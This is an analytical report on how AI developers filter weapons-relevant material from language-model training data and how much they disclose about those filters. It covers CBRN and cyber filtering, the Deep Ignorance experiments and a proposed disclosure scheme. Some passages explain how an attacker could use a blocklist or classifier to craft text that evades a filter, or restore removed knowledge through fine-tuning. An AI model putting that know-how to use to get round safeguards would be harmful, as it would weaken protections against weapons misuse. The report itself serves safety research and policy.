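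The card lists the safeguards Meta applied during training: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and synthetic data that teaches the model to handle personal information with care. None of these removes anything from the corpus. A weapons filter would belong in this list, so the card gets the label "said nothing" and the grade of step one, silence. Meta also refers readers to a separate evaluation report and to the safety report for Muse Spark, its larger model. A statement about filtering in either could raise the grade.

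Meta, like OpenAI, justified release by comparing its model with others. Meta writes that Glimmer falls outside the "Frontier AI" category of its own safety framework because it is less capable than Muse Spark. It still assessed the model, rated its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower", and noted that it performs like other models of its size and below larger open ones. Such arguments depend on what other developers have already released. OpenAI allowed that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was available, and if every developer adds a little, the baseline for the next comparison rises. A successful filter would instead support a claim about what the model itself lacks.

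Glimmer's training also makes a filter claim harder to make. *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Meta trained it partly on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation, and on material in more than 100 languages. A teacher model that has learned hazardous biology can pass some of it on in its answers, so a filter applied only to Glimmer's web pages would have missed an important source. Any future claim about a distilled model should cover the teacher's outputs, and ideally the teacher's own training data. On the day Glimmer came out, Mark Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon", and the same question will arise for that model.

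### General content filters and weapons filters

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, define pretraining filtering as removing information relevant to a dual-use capability, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. They write that it is "widely used in production models" and cite the papers on Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Dolma, an open training corpus. A reader could easily conclude that the developers of all three removed weapons-relevant text.

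The citation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because developers use the word "filter" for several operations that have little to do with weapons. For example, the methods section of a published paper on a dangerous virus would still reach the model after four kinds of filtering, even if each worked as intended. A filter for personal data might mask the authors' email addresses. A tool that matches files against known child abuse material would pass the text, and so would a classifier for toxic language, since it contains no insults, slurs or sexual content. A quality filter tuned to keep scientific writing would probably rank it near the top.

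Anyone relying on the "widely used" sentence should check whether the three cited documents name a weapons domain and describe what the developer removed from it. Passages about personal data, abuse material or toxic text do not count, and neither do general references to "safety" or "harmful content". UK AISI's own post on open-weight models is more cautious than the later paper. It states that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have "reported investigating" the filtering of "certain harmful content", and that their methods and how well they work are not publicly known.

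Test scores offer a partial check on the optimistic reading. Meta's card compares Glimmer with three other open-weight models on tests of hazardous or closely related knowledge, including WMDP and VCT, a virology troubleshooting test.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
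| VCT, virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance (25%) on the biology part of WMDP. All four models in Meta's table answer more than 80% of those questions correctly. It is therefore very unlikely that any of their developers successfully ran a filter as broad as O'Brien's over the whole corpus.

These developers may have filtered some data despite the scores. A company could remove a narrow set of dangerous protocols and keep the background biology that WMDP covers. WMDP is also public, so its questions may have been in a model's training data. The Gemma document that Maiwald and colleagues cite dates from 2025 and may describe an earlier model than Gemma 4. Still, a claim that filtering is common in production is not a reason to expect production models to lack knowledge of weapons-adjacent biology.

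Developers of specialised biological models have been much more precise. Maiwald and colleagues describe two open examples. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. They reported that the model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins.

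These developers could be precise because biological databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. A developer can turn a policy such as "no viruses that infect eukaryotes" almost directly into a list of entries, and an outsider with the same database can rebuild the list and dispute borderline cases. Web text has no such labels, so the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide, page by page, whether a discussion of viral transmission is a news story, a textbook chapter or information that would help someone build a weapon. That explains some of the vagueness in the documents about general-purpose models, though a developer could still publish the instructions it gave to its classifier.

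### The grades

As with the closed models, each grade rests on the wording of the document listed.

| Developer | Model and document | Date | Short quotation | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, model card | August 2025 | "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" | 3, weapons domain named |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, companion paper | August 2025 | "downsampled by a factor of approximately two" | 3, weapons domain named |
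| O'Brien and colleagues | Research models, paper and blog post | August 2025 | "The blocklist contains ~6k terms" | 5, figures given |
| Reflection AI | Beam, technical report | 2026 | "filtered harmful content and PII" | 2, unspecific |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, model card | August 2026 | "curated and enriched by external vendor networks" | 1, silence |

The pattern resembles the one among closed developers. The only step-five disclosure concerns models built for research, and the clearest statement about a general-purpose commercial release is more than a year old. Five rows are too few to establish a trend, but I see no sign in them that open-weight developers explain more than closed ones, even though they depend more on filtering.

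Several important model families remain ungraded: Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron, Mistral Large 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, the current GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiMo models, and fully open projects such as OLMo. Putting them at step one would mean claiming that their developers have said nothing about filtering, which could only be confirmed by searching each model's card, technical report and EU training summary. Their WMDP scores, where available, cannot be used to grade them either.

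There is some reason to expect low grades for the Chinese models. Researchers at F5 Labs, a security group quoted by Help Net Security, write that developers of Chinese open-weight models do not disclose the training data in most cases. This is limited evidence, since a company can keep its training data secret and still describe its weapons filter in full.

For the missing rows, the developer's own copy of the card is a better source than repackaged copies, because repackagers sometimes shorten or rearrange it. The technical report usually has the longest account of the data.

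### What publishing the corpus adds

Open weights let outsiders thoroughly test what a model knows, but they reveal little about filtering because nobody can recover a list of training documents from the parameters. If the developer also publishes its corpus, outsiders can search it for a particular paper, draw a random sample for experts to label, or run a different filter over the same text and study where the two filters' results differ. Specialists could then check the filtering policy against the documents instead of arguing over a sentence in a model card.

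The published text is normally what the filter kept, which limits what outsiders can calculate. Suppose a developer publishes a billion kept documents, and experts find three hazardous ones in a random sample of 100,000. This suggests that about 30,000 hazardous documents leaked through, with a wide margin of error because the estimate rests on three finds. Those could be a small share of the hazardous documents in the original data or most of them. Calculating the filter's recall, the share of hazardous documents it caught, also requires figures on what it removed. If the developer reports that it removed two million documents, half of them hazardous, the filter caught one million out of roughly 1.03 million, a recall of about 97%.

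Publishing the data a filter removes would give readers a ready-made collection of hazardous text. If the original corpus is public, publishing the remaining data can have nearly the same effect, because anyone could compare the two and find everything the filter flagged. O'Brien and colleagues drew most of their training text from DCLM, which anyone can download. They could be fairly open because they targeted material that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge but not itself unsafe. A developer that filters out the dangerous material itself might reasonably publish the filter's performance and let a few vetted specialists see the rest.

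Many companies cannot publish a whole corpus. Meta lists third-party data and data from its own products among Glimmer's sources, so publishing the corpus would raise licensing and privacy problems.

Full publication would let outsiders examine the policy, the leakage and much of the coverage, as long as the developer included its midtraining and fine-tuning data. It would not prove that the developer trained the model on the published files.

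## Deciding whether to filter

A developer has to decide whether to filter before it knows how dangerous its model will be. Testers need a trained model to measure weapons-related ability, and by then the developer has paid for pretraining. Repeating it would cost millions of dollars even for gpt-oss-120b, and Beam has roughly four times as many parameters. If the tests find dangerous abilities, the developer can try unlearning, add safeguards to its service, withhold the model or pay for another pretraining run.

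Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little. A developer that keeps the removed data can train the model on it later, as Maiwald and colleagues did with little compute for their protein model. No similarly reliable method removes knowledge that a model has learned. This is a reason to filter when in doubt, though a modest one, because a language model trained on advanced biology only at the end may not use it as well as one trained on it throughout.

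The developer also has to choose how much harmless text to remove. In their stricter setting, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document that their keyword list flagged, about one in twelve. When they let a classifier clear some of the flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining, the share removed at that stage fell from 9.4% to 5.0%. They replaced the deleted documents with biology documents the classifier had approved, so that the model still trained on a similar amount of science.

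### What filtering offers

Computing cost is a poor reason not to filter. O'Brien and colleagues' whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost $11,500 at $4 each. Filtering Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens at the same cost per token would come to about half a million dollars. Filtering costs grow with the amount of text, while training costs also grow with the size of the model, so filtering should take a smaller share of the budget as models get bigger.

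Expert labour may well cost more. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues reused that work. A developer with its own definition of hazardous data would have to pay specialists to write the policy and label examples.

The main benefit of filtering is that every copy of the model's weights lacks the knowledge, which is harder to restore by fine-tuning than knowledge that other methods have only suppressed.

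Filtering also helps closed developers by limiting what a thief could do with stolen weights and what a user could extract with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model still lacks the relevant knowledge after determined tampering, its developer has good evidence that it cannot help with a weapon. Refusals alone provide much weaker evidence of this.

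### Anthropic's objections and the replies

In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, made a fuller case against filtering than any of the company's product documents. He wrote that Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and did not think it was the right fit. A member of the Deep Ignorance team replied in a personal capacity.

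Wei's post partly answers a question that Anthropic's training summary and Transparency Hub leave open, but he did not name any models. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4 system card among the documents in which developers mention filtering harmful content. Anthropic may have filtered some models and not others.

Wei reported that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities. That fits the published experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose filter left two thirds of the above-chance CBRN score intact. The reply was that the result depends on how well Anthropic filtered. Wei's post contains no figures that would show whether Anthropic used a simple keyword list or several stages, what it put in place of the removed documents, whether it tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks, or whether it ran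 these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The Deep Ignorance models scored near chance on weapons-adjacent biology, but this does not refute Wei, because the filter used on their training data removed one document in twelve, which is not narrow. Both sides may be right about the filters they tried.

**Broad filters can make models less useful to scientists.** Anthropic had mixed results with broader filtering, and Wei expected that better results would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify this. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information someone needs to make a biological weapon also helps others make an antidote or a vaccine.

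The Deep Ignorance researcher answered that replacing the removed documents with general biology recovers most of the lost harmless knowledge, and that the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on ordinary biology questions. But those questions came from high-school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genomics because both overlap heavily with WMDP. Their results therefore give little evidence about the subjects in which a vaccine developer would notice the loss, and Wei's objection still applies to such customers.

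**Models can look things up.** Wei expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly do their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering such data, and he wrote that it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". Another participant argued that even a perfectly filtered model could find hazardous text online, so its developer would still need to monitor its use or train it not to help, and those safeguards would make the filter redundant.

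That conclusion holds only if the other safeguards are nearly perfect. O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers on a running service will always miss some attacks, so an extra layer still has value. They also found that circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, is a partial remedy. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering hazardous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. An attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text could still get answers, so the combination is more useful in a monitored service than in a public release.

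O'Brien and colleagues (2025) played down the danger of a model using search, arguing that anyone with a search tool could use it without the model. O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a page of his short posts on the forum LessWrong, he calls that reasoning a product of the chatbot era. He writes that although he can program, he still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture".

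**Capable models might work out what was filtered.** Several people in these discussions suggested that a capable enough model could derive dangerous knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, since humans once did. Nobody offered a test of this on weapons. In experiments on models of up to a few billion parameters, filtering had a bigger effect on the larger models, which is some evidence against this. But those experiments mostly measured knowledge, and deriving the missing knowledge takes reasoning, which models this small do badly. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

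**Closed developers have alternatives to filtering training data.** Wei prefers Constitutional Classifiers, filters on live traffic that Anthropic trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company can update them when a new jailbreak appears or extend them to a new threat, whereas changing a pretraining filter means retraining the model. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities.

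These measures also limit scientists. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable model routes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, so an ordinary biologist using Fable gets a weaker model for much of their work. Anthropic can lift this restriction for a vetted laboratory at any time, but it could not restore knowledge that it had never trained into the model. The Deep Ignorance researcher accepted that the trade-off is debatable for closed models but argued that these alternatives do not exist for open-weight models.

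Neither side can measure how much a filter reduces the chance of an attack, which is what matters most. The Irish Times quotes Steph Guerra of RAND as saying that researchers cannot test someone actually building a biological weapon. Developers have to judge from indirect tests, which they can reasonably weigh differently.

### Why cyber is different

The weapons filters that developers describe mostly target biology or CBRN. Their models can also help people attack computer systems, but hacking knowledge is harder to separate from knowledge that customers pay for. Understanding why code is insecure helps a programmer both fix it and exploit it. The security advisories, bug reports and patch discussions that could teach a model to hack also teach it to write reliable software.

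There is also a commercial reason. Someone replying to O'Brien proposed removing everything about programming and hacking from training data, but doubted that any developer would, because coding ability is one of the main economic incentives for building these systems. Few companies would lose as much by giving up advanced virology.

The overlap may still be partial. Another participant on O'Brien's page argued that language models are much better at spotting insecure code than at developing a working exploit, which requires a long chain of correct steps. If so, a developer might remove material on building exploits and keep most of what a defender needs. O'Brien wants to test whether filtering can remove offensive skill without harming ordinary software engineering. He suspects this is difficult, though he once thought the same about filtering in biology.

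Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, tried something close to this. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did this because it did not want to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it published the weights in early November.

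On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the problems, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about nine tenths as many problems. O'Brien calls the results weak and complains that the headlines missed this. No outsider had verified the figures when Moonshot announced them.

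Moonshot also started filtering later in training than O'Brien's team, which filtered the pretraining data as well. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from the midtraining data and the reinforcement learning environments. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that it uses the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in later training. If he is right, K3.1 Pro still contains whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, which would help explain the modest effect. It would also show that a developer can filter later training data without repeating the expensive pretraining run.

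Moonshot had reason to filter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, on a set of exploit-development tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the evaluation, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro beat K3 on Moonshot's own test. Releasing K3.1 Pro therefore probably increased what attackers can do with open weights, although Moonshot says closed models remain ahead.

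### Between filtering and keeping everything

A developer that wants to lose less useful text can filter tokens instead of documents. For example, if a news article about a hospital includes two sentences on drug doses, a document filter keeps or deletes the whole article, while a token filter removes only those two sentences. Rathi and Radford tried two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but never trains on predicting them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

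Removing tokens had a much larger effect than filtering out whole documents. The researchers estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as their filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 1/7,000 of the original amount after token removal and 1/30 after document filtering. Performance on biology, the subject closest to their medical stand-in, fell only slightly.

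Token filtering also eases the worry that a model cannot learn to refuse questions about a subject it was not trained on. After the same refusal training, token-filtered models declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could teach such a model to refuse the whole subject but would struggle to make it refuse only parts of it.

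Another approach keeps the knowledge but confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. Normally, each training example slightly adjusts parameters throughout the model. In gradient routing, which Rathi and Radford credit to teams led by Cloud and Shilov, the developer lets examples labelled hazardous adjust only a reserved group of parameters. One pretraining run then yields both a complete model for vetted users and a version for general use with that group deleted. Roland and colleagues also try to control access through the way they pretrain a model.

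In principle, gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the model may learn on its own to store knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text in the reserved parameters. It protects less well against theft, because anyone who steals the complete model gets the reserved parameters too. A developer that publishes weights would have to delete those parameters first, and outsiders would have to trust that the hazardous knowledge was confined to them.

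The Deep Ignorance researcher suggested a simpler way to produce two versions. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data and copies it. The original, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate, goes to the general public, whom he puts at more than 99% of users. The copy is trained further on the removed text and goes only to registered users such as biologists. Filtered models can relearn a subject easily, which is a weakness in open-weight models but an advantage here. O'Brien and colleagues mention a still cheaper option for closed models, which is to keep one filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the sensitive material. This works because filtered models can use what they read.

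### How the balance differs by developer

The table separates the reasons that developers or their staff have given in public from reasons that are only inferred from their circumstances.

| Developer | What it did | Stated reasons | Inferred reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (closed) | Judged filtering the wrong fit for chemical and biological weapons | Narrow filters did little; broad ones would harm science; live classifiers adapt better | Revenue from science customers |
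| Moonshot AI (large, open-weight) | Removed cyber data from later training and kept general coding | Avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with open weights | Coding revenue; draft Chinese export controls; reputation |
| EleutherAI (small, open-weight) | Filtered weapons-adjacent biology from research models | Suppressing knowledge after training can work only behind a monitored service | Little commercial loss from weaker biology |

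The case for filtering is fairly weak for a closed laboratory, because the laboratory can monitor users, update its classifiers and sell access to advanced biology capabilities to vetted customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Claude science event in June that trusted-access programmes could build on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous material, according to the Irish Times. This suggests he sees those companies as customers. Filtering still protects against misuse if the model's weights are stolen or its classifiers fail. Producing both a filtered and a complete version from one training run would give the laboratory most of that benefit while keeping its scientific customers, provided it protects the complete version.

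Large open-weight developers stand to gain the most from filtering because their models are capable enough to matter and they cannot monitor what people do with the downloaded copies. For the same reasons, they also take the greatest risk by relying on it. O'Brien wants these companies to invest heavily in making models that resist tampering, because he thinks they have barely begun to use even the simple method. A company that also sells access to its models could offer the unfiltered version through its own monitored service and publish only the filtered weights. The Indian Express reports that China proposed controls on AI tools for making malware the week before Moonshot's announcement, but the company's published explanation does not connect the two.

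EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind Deep Ignorance, is an example of a small developer. O'Brien and colleagues write on its blog that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where people reach a model through an interface that the developer monitors, which small open-weight developers rarely have. Their released code lowers the cost of filtering for others. But small developers' models are usually weaker, so filtering their data prevents less harm. Many small developers also start from another company's pretrained model, so that company has already determined whether the model learned the material.

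## Why details are withheld

Developers rarely explain why they publish so little about their filters. OpenAI comes closest, noting that it left some details out of its public account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, but that note isn't specific to data filtering.

Outsiders have had to guess why developers withhold these details. Stella Biderman told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing how they pretrain their models, both for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues, including Biderman, give the same two reasons on EleutherAI's blog. Their account is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from a laboratory that wants companies to be more open.

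Safety is another possible reason, since published details could lead readers to dangerous text or help someone get such text past the filter. A company may also fear the consequences of admitting what its filter found or missed. Each of these reasons justifies keeping some details secret, but together they don't justify everything developers leave out.

### Pointing readers to dangerous text

The most sensitive output of a filter is the set of documents it removed, because they would supply good training text for restoring the missing knowledge to a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding such text may be the main obstacle, since anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

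How much a filter's details would help an attacker depends on how precise the filter is. The team's keyword list flagged roughly 35 million pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Even the more selective filter, which added a classifier, removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Someone looking for dangerous biology would probably do better with a search engine than with either filter.

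The team also tried a much higher classifier threshold, which removed only 0.9% of pretraining documents (just under four million). That smaller set presumably contains a larger share of relevant text. The more precise a developer's filter is, the more dangerous its removed documents are as a collection. Publishing the classifier's score for each document would increase the danger, because a reader could sort by score and start with the highest-scoring documents.

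A blocklist usually reveals less. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 of their 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly". Most of the sample is vocabulary from textbooks and research papers. A short list written by weapons specialists would be more sensitive, since the name of an obscure technique can itself be a useful hint.

The risk of leading someone to a particular document doesn't justify withholding the number of filter terms, the share of documents removed or the filter's error rates, because these figures don't identify any document. It also doesn't justify withholding the broad topics that a policy covers, because governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

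### Getting text past the filter

Someone who knew the filtering rules could write hazardous text that would pass the filter, then post it where web crawlers might collect it for training. Under O'Brien and colleagues' rule, for example, a document containing only one listed term passes without further review, so a writer with the full list could check a draft against it. Access to the trained classifier would help more, because the writer could keep revising the text until it scored below the threshold.

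The threshold is nearly useless without the classifier that computes the scores. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs, which is 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers have also described the common filtering techniques in published papers, and Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering.

It is also unclear who would make this effort. Whoever writes the text must already have the dangerous knowledge, and the text must pass deduplication and quality filtering and appear often enough for a model to learn it. Anyone who wants an open-weight model to use a particular document can put it in the prompt. The threat is more plausible from someone who wants to spread the knowledge to strangers.

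Nobody can add text to a corpus after the developer has finished collecting it, so filter rules published after that point can only help people evade later filters. A developer that rewrote its rules for every model could publish the old ones without helping anyone evade the new ones. A developer that reuses a filter has to keep the rules secret for longer. OpenAI, for example, reused its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss about a year later.

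### Protecting the data recipe

Competition is a good reason to keep a data recipe secret, since a rival would benefit from knowing which sources a developer bought, how it mixed them, how often it repeated the best ones and how it generated synthetic text. A weapons filter has much less commercial value, because a rival that copied one would mainly get a model that knew less about certain kinds of biology and chemistry.

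In a comment on the forum post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, a reader who was studying data filtering complained that OpenAI had not indicated how much effort it put into the filter, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the pipeline was. The reader expected that a company could share "far more details" without giving away trade secrets.

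The comment gives no argument for this, but it seems right about all three omissions. The share of text removed doesn't reveal where the text came from. A rival could learn little from the number of filtering stages or the type of classifier that isn't already in published research. A figure for expert hours or computing time would reveal a small part of the budget. Document counts still need some care, since a developer that reported removing two million of 300 million documents from a licensed collection would reveal the collection's size. Percentages avoid this problem.

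Reflection AI's report on Beam is further evidence that trade secrecy doesn't fully explain why developers withhold details. The company published the make-up of its corpus and the effects of its quality rules, which a competitor would find useful, but mentioned its removal of harmful content only in a brief phrase. It may have had other reasons for saying so little, or it may not have thought the subject important.

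There is a stronger reason to keep the trained classifier secret. A classifier that separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology can also help a developer collect good biology text, and O'Brien and colleagues used theirs this way to choose replacement documents. The labelled examples used to train it may also have taken specialists a lot of time to produce. A company could reasonably withhold both and still publish how well the classifier works.

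Biderman also objects to the excuse that training data is too large for anyone to know what it contains. She told Fortune that OpenAI in particular likes to describe its data as "unfathomably large". Her team's filter went through more than 400 million documents, which she sees as showing that this is wrong. The excuse is especially weak for filtering, because a program that checks each document can also count how many it removes.

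### Avoiding copyright suits

If a developer published web addresses, book titles or a fingerprint of each document, authors and publishers could check whether it had used their work, and some might sue. Publishing samples of removed documents could itself infringe copyright.

A developer can describe a weapons filter without disclosing its training sources, but reporting where the removed documents came from may reveal some of them. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from their final training stage came from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. If a commercial developer reported a similar breakdown, it would confirm that it had trained on many journal articles, and publishers might use that against it.

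Copyright is a reason to withhold titles, addresses and samples, but a weak reason to withhold a list of the broad types of source the filter covered. Developers that offer models in the EU have already disclosed some information about their training sources. OpenAI's training summary for Astra, for example, lists research and patent repositories. If OpenAI added that its weapons filter covered those repositories, biosecurity specialists would learn something important, while publishers would learn almost nothing new about their copyright claims.

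Developers can avoid most of the problem by using text they have permission to publish. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, according to *The Common Pile v0.1*, and released it with models trained for one and two trillion tokens. Beam's pretraining run was more than ten times as long, so a developer working at that scale would probably also need other sources.

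### Admitting what the filter found or missed

No developer cites embarrassment or legal liability as a reason for withholding details, but both give developers an incentive to do so. An honest account of a filter includes its failures. If a corpus contains a million hazardous documents and the filter catches 95% of them, 50,000 remain. Journalists could put that number in a headline, and after an attack, lawyers could cite it as proof that the company knew hazardous documents remained. A rival that wrote only "we filter harmful content" would face much less of this risk.

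OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows how disclosure can attract criticism. The forum post on gpt-oss pointed out that the model showed no substantial loss on any biology task, including the virology test, where filtering should have made a difference. Its writer guessed that the filter did very little, but gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. A developer that said nothing about filtering would have avoided that discussion. However, the commenter who wanted more detail first welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that filtering was part of its safeguards.

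Moonshot AI published less flattering numbers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and seems to have suffered even less, because, O'Brien complains, the headlines left out the weak results. He adds that one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or using a safety measure mainly for publicity. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that publishing figures does only modest harm to a developer's reputation.

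Developers sometimes withhold safety information even when publishing it would neither endanger the public nor reveal how they build their training data. When METR reviewed the fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss, it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model as High risk. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were, although METR was working under a nondisclosure agreement. These thresholds are test scores, and publishing them would let outsiders check whether the company had followed its own rules without revealing any pathogen or data source. However, OpenAI says it also weighs threat models and safeguards, so the scores alone would not determine a rating.

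Safety justifies keeping some details of a filter's failures private. Recall figures for each type of weapon would show attackers which subjects the model probably still knows. Publishing examples of missed documents would be worse, because the documents are hazardous and also show what gets past the filter. An overall recall figure would not reveal which subjects or documents the filter missed.

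### What the Deep Ignorance team released

The release by O'Brien and colleagues is a useful test of how much a developer can publish. It included the filtering rules, thresholds and removal rates, the prompts that produced the blocklist, a sample of the removed documents and the blocklist's accuracy. On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the targeted ones, and 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were targeted ones. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, the web page for the twin model trained without filtering, links to the code and describes a set of 18 models. A capable model trained on real weapons text would be dangerous to release, but this twin is weaker than other open models of its size.

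O'Brien and colleagues withheld the complete set of removed documents "in an abundance of caution". They published the original corpora, but the same collection has no filtered version to compare them with. This makes the removed documents harder to obtain, but someone determined could still approximate the set. The prompts are public, and researchers can apply for the labelled papers from which the team built its blocklist. With those, they could generate a similar blocklist and search the public corpora for its terms, which needs little computing power.

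The team left out the filter's accuracy on its real training data for a different reason. It never measured that accuracy, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. Companies may also never have produced some of the other information they appear to be hiding.

WMDP was more cautious. It published its questions but gave the related biology papers only to people who registered. It kept its own blocklist private and did not reveal which paper each question came from. A company that filters real weapons information, rather than a proxy for it, should expect to withhold more than O'Brien and colleagues did.

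### Sorting the details

The table sorts details by the harm publishing them would do. An auditor may need to test some of the items that stay inside the company, but can do so on the company's systems without taking copies.

| Detail | Who should see it | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topics the policy covers | Everyone | Broad topics reveal no methods |
| Type of filter and number of stages | Everyone | Published research already describes the options |
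| Training stages and broad types of source covered | Everyone | EU summaries already disclose many source types |
| Percentage of documents removed | Everyone | Reveals neither documents nor the size of a source |
| Overall recall and precision | Everyone | The main risk is embarrassment |
| Difference in test scores from an unfiltered twin | Everyone | The main risk is embarrassment |
| Full blocklist and detailed labelling instructions | Vetted auditor | Could help text get past a filter still in use |
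| Recall for each type of weapon | Vetted auditor | Shows what the model probably still knows |
| Random samples of kept and removed documents | Vetted auditor | May contain hazardous or copyrighted text |
| Names and sizes of individual sources | Vetted auditor | Trade secrets and copyright |
| Trained classifier | Company only | Lets an author test drafts; has commercial value |
| Complete removed set, with scores | Company only | Ready-made data for adversarial fine-tuning |
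| Weights of a capable unfiltered twin | Company only | Contain the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude |

A developer could reach step five of the disclosure scale by publishing only the details marked "everyone". It might also move some other details into that group over time. For instance, retiring a blocklist removes most of the risk of evasion, so the developer could then publish the list if specialists agree that the terms themselves are harmless.

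## What a checkable disclosure contains

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers made about their models in 16 public documents. Using only the information released with each claim, a reader could validate 21% of them, or about 13. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer left out part of the test procedure, or readers had no access to the context of the evaluation. The sample is small, and Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept.

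Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Neither audit deals specifically with filtering, but a sentence such as "we filtered harmful content from our pretraining data" has every weakness that Chaudhury found. A developer can fix the wording and describe the procedure by writing more, but it also has to give outsiders access.

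### Ten fields

A checkable disclosure needs the ten fields below.

| Field | What the developer writes | What a reader can then rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Content policy and its authors | Topics it treats as hazardous, topics it deliberately keeps, and who drew the line | That "harmful" meant only abuse material or insults, or that no weapons specialist was involved |
| Sources and training stages | Each type of source and each stage, with the filter that ran on it | That the filter skipped the scientific papers or the fine-tuning data |
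| Filter stages and thresholds | The kinds of filter, their order, and the rule for removing a document | That "filtering" meant a general quality filter |
| Recall and precision | Both figures, with the size and origin of the labelled test set | That the filter misses most of its target, at least in text like the test set |
| Share removed | Percentage of documents and of tokens, for each type of source | That the filter removed almost nothing, or removed a whole subject |
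| Leakage | Estimated number of hazardous documents left, with a range and the sampling method | That far more hazardous text remains than the top of the range |
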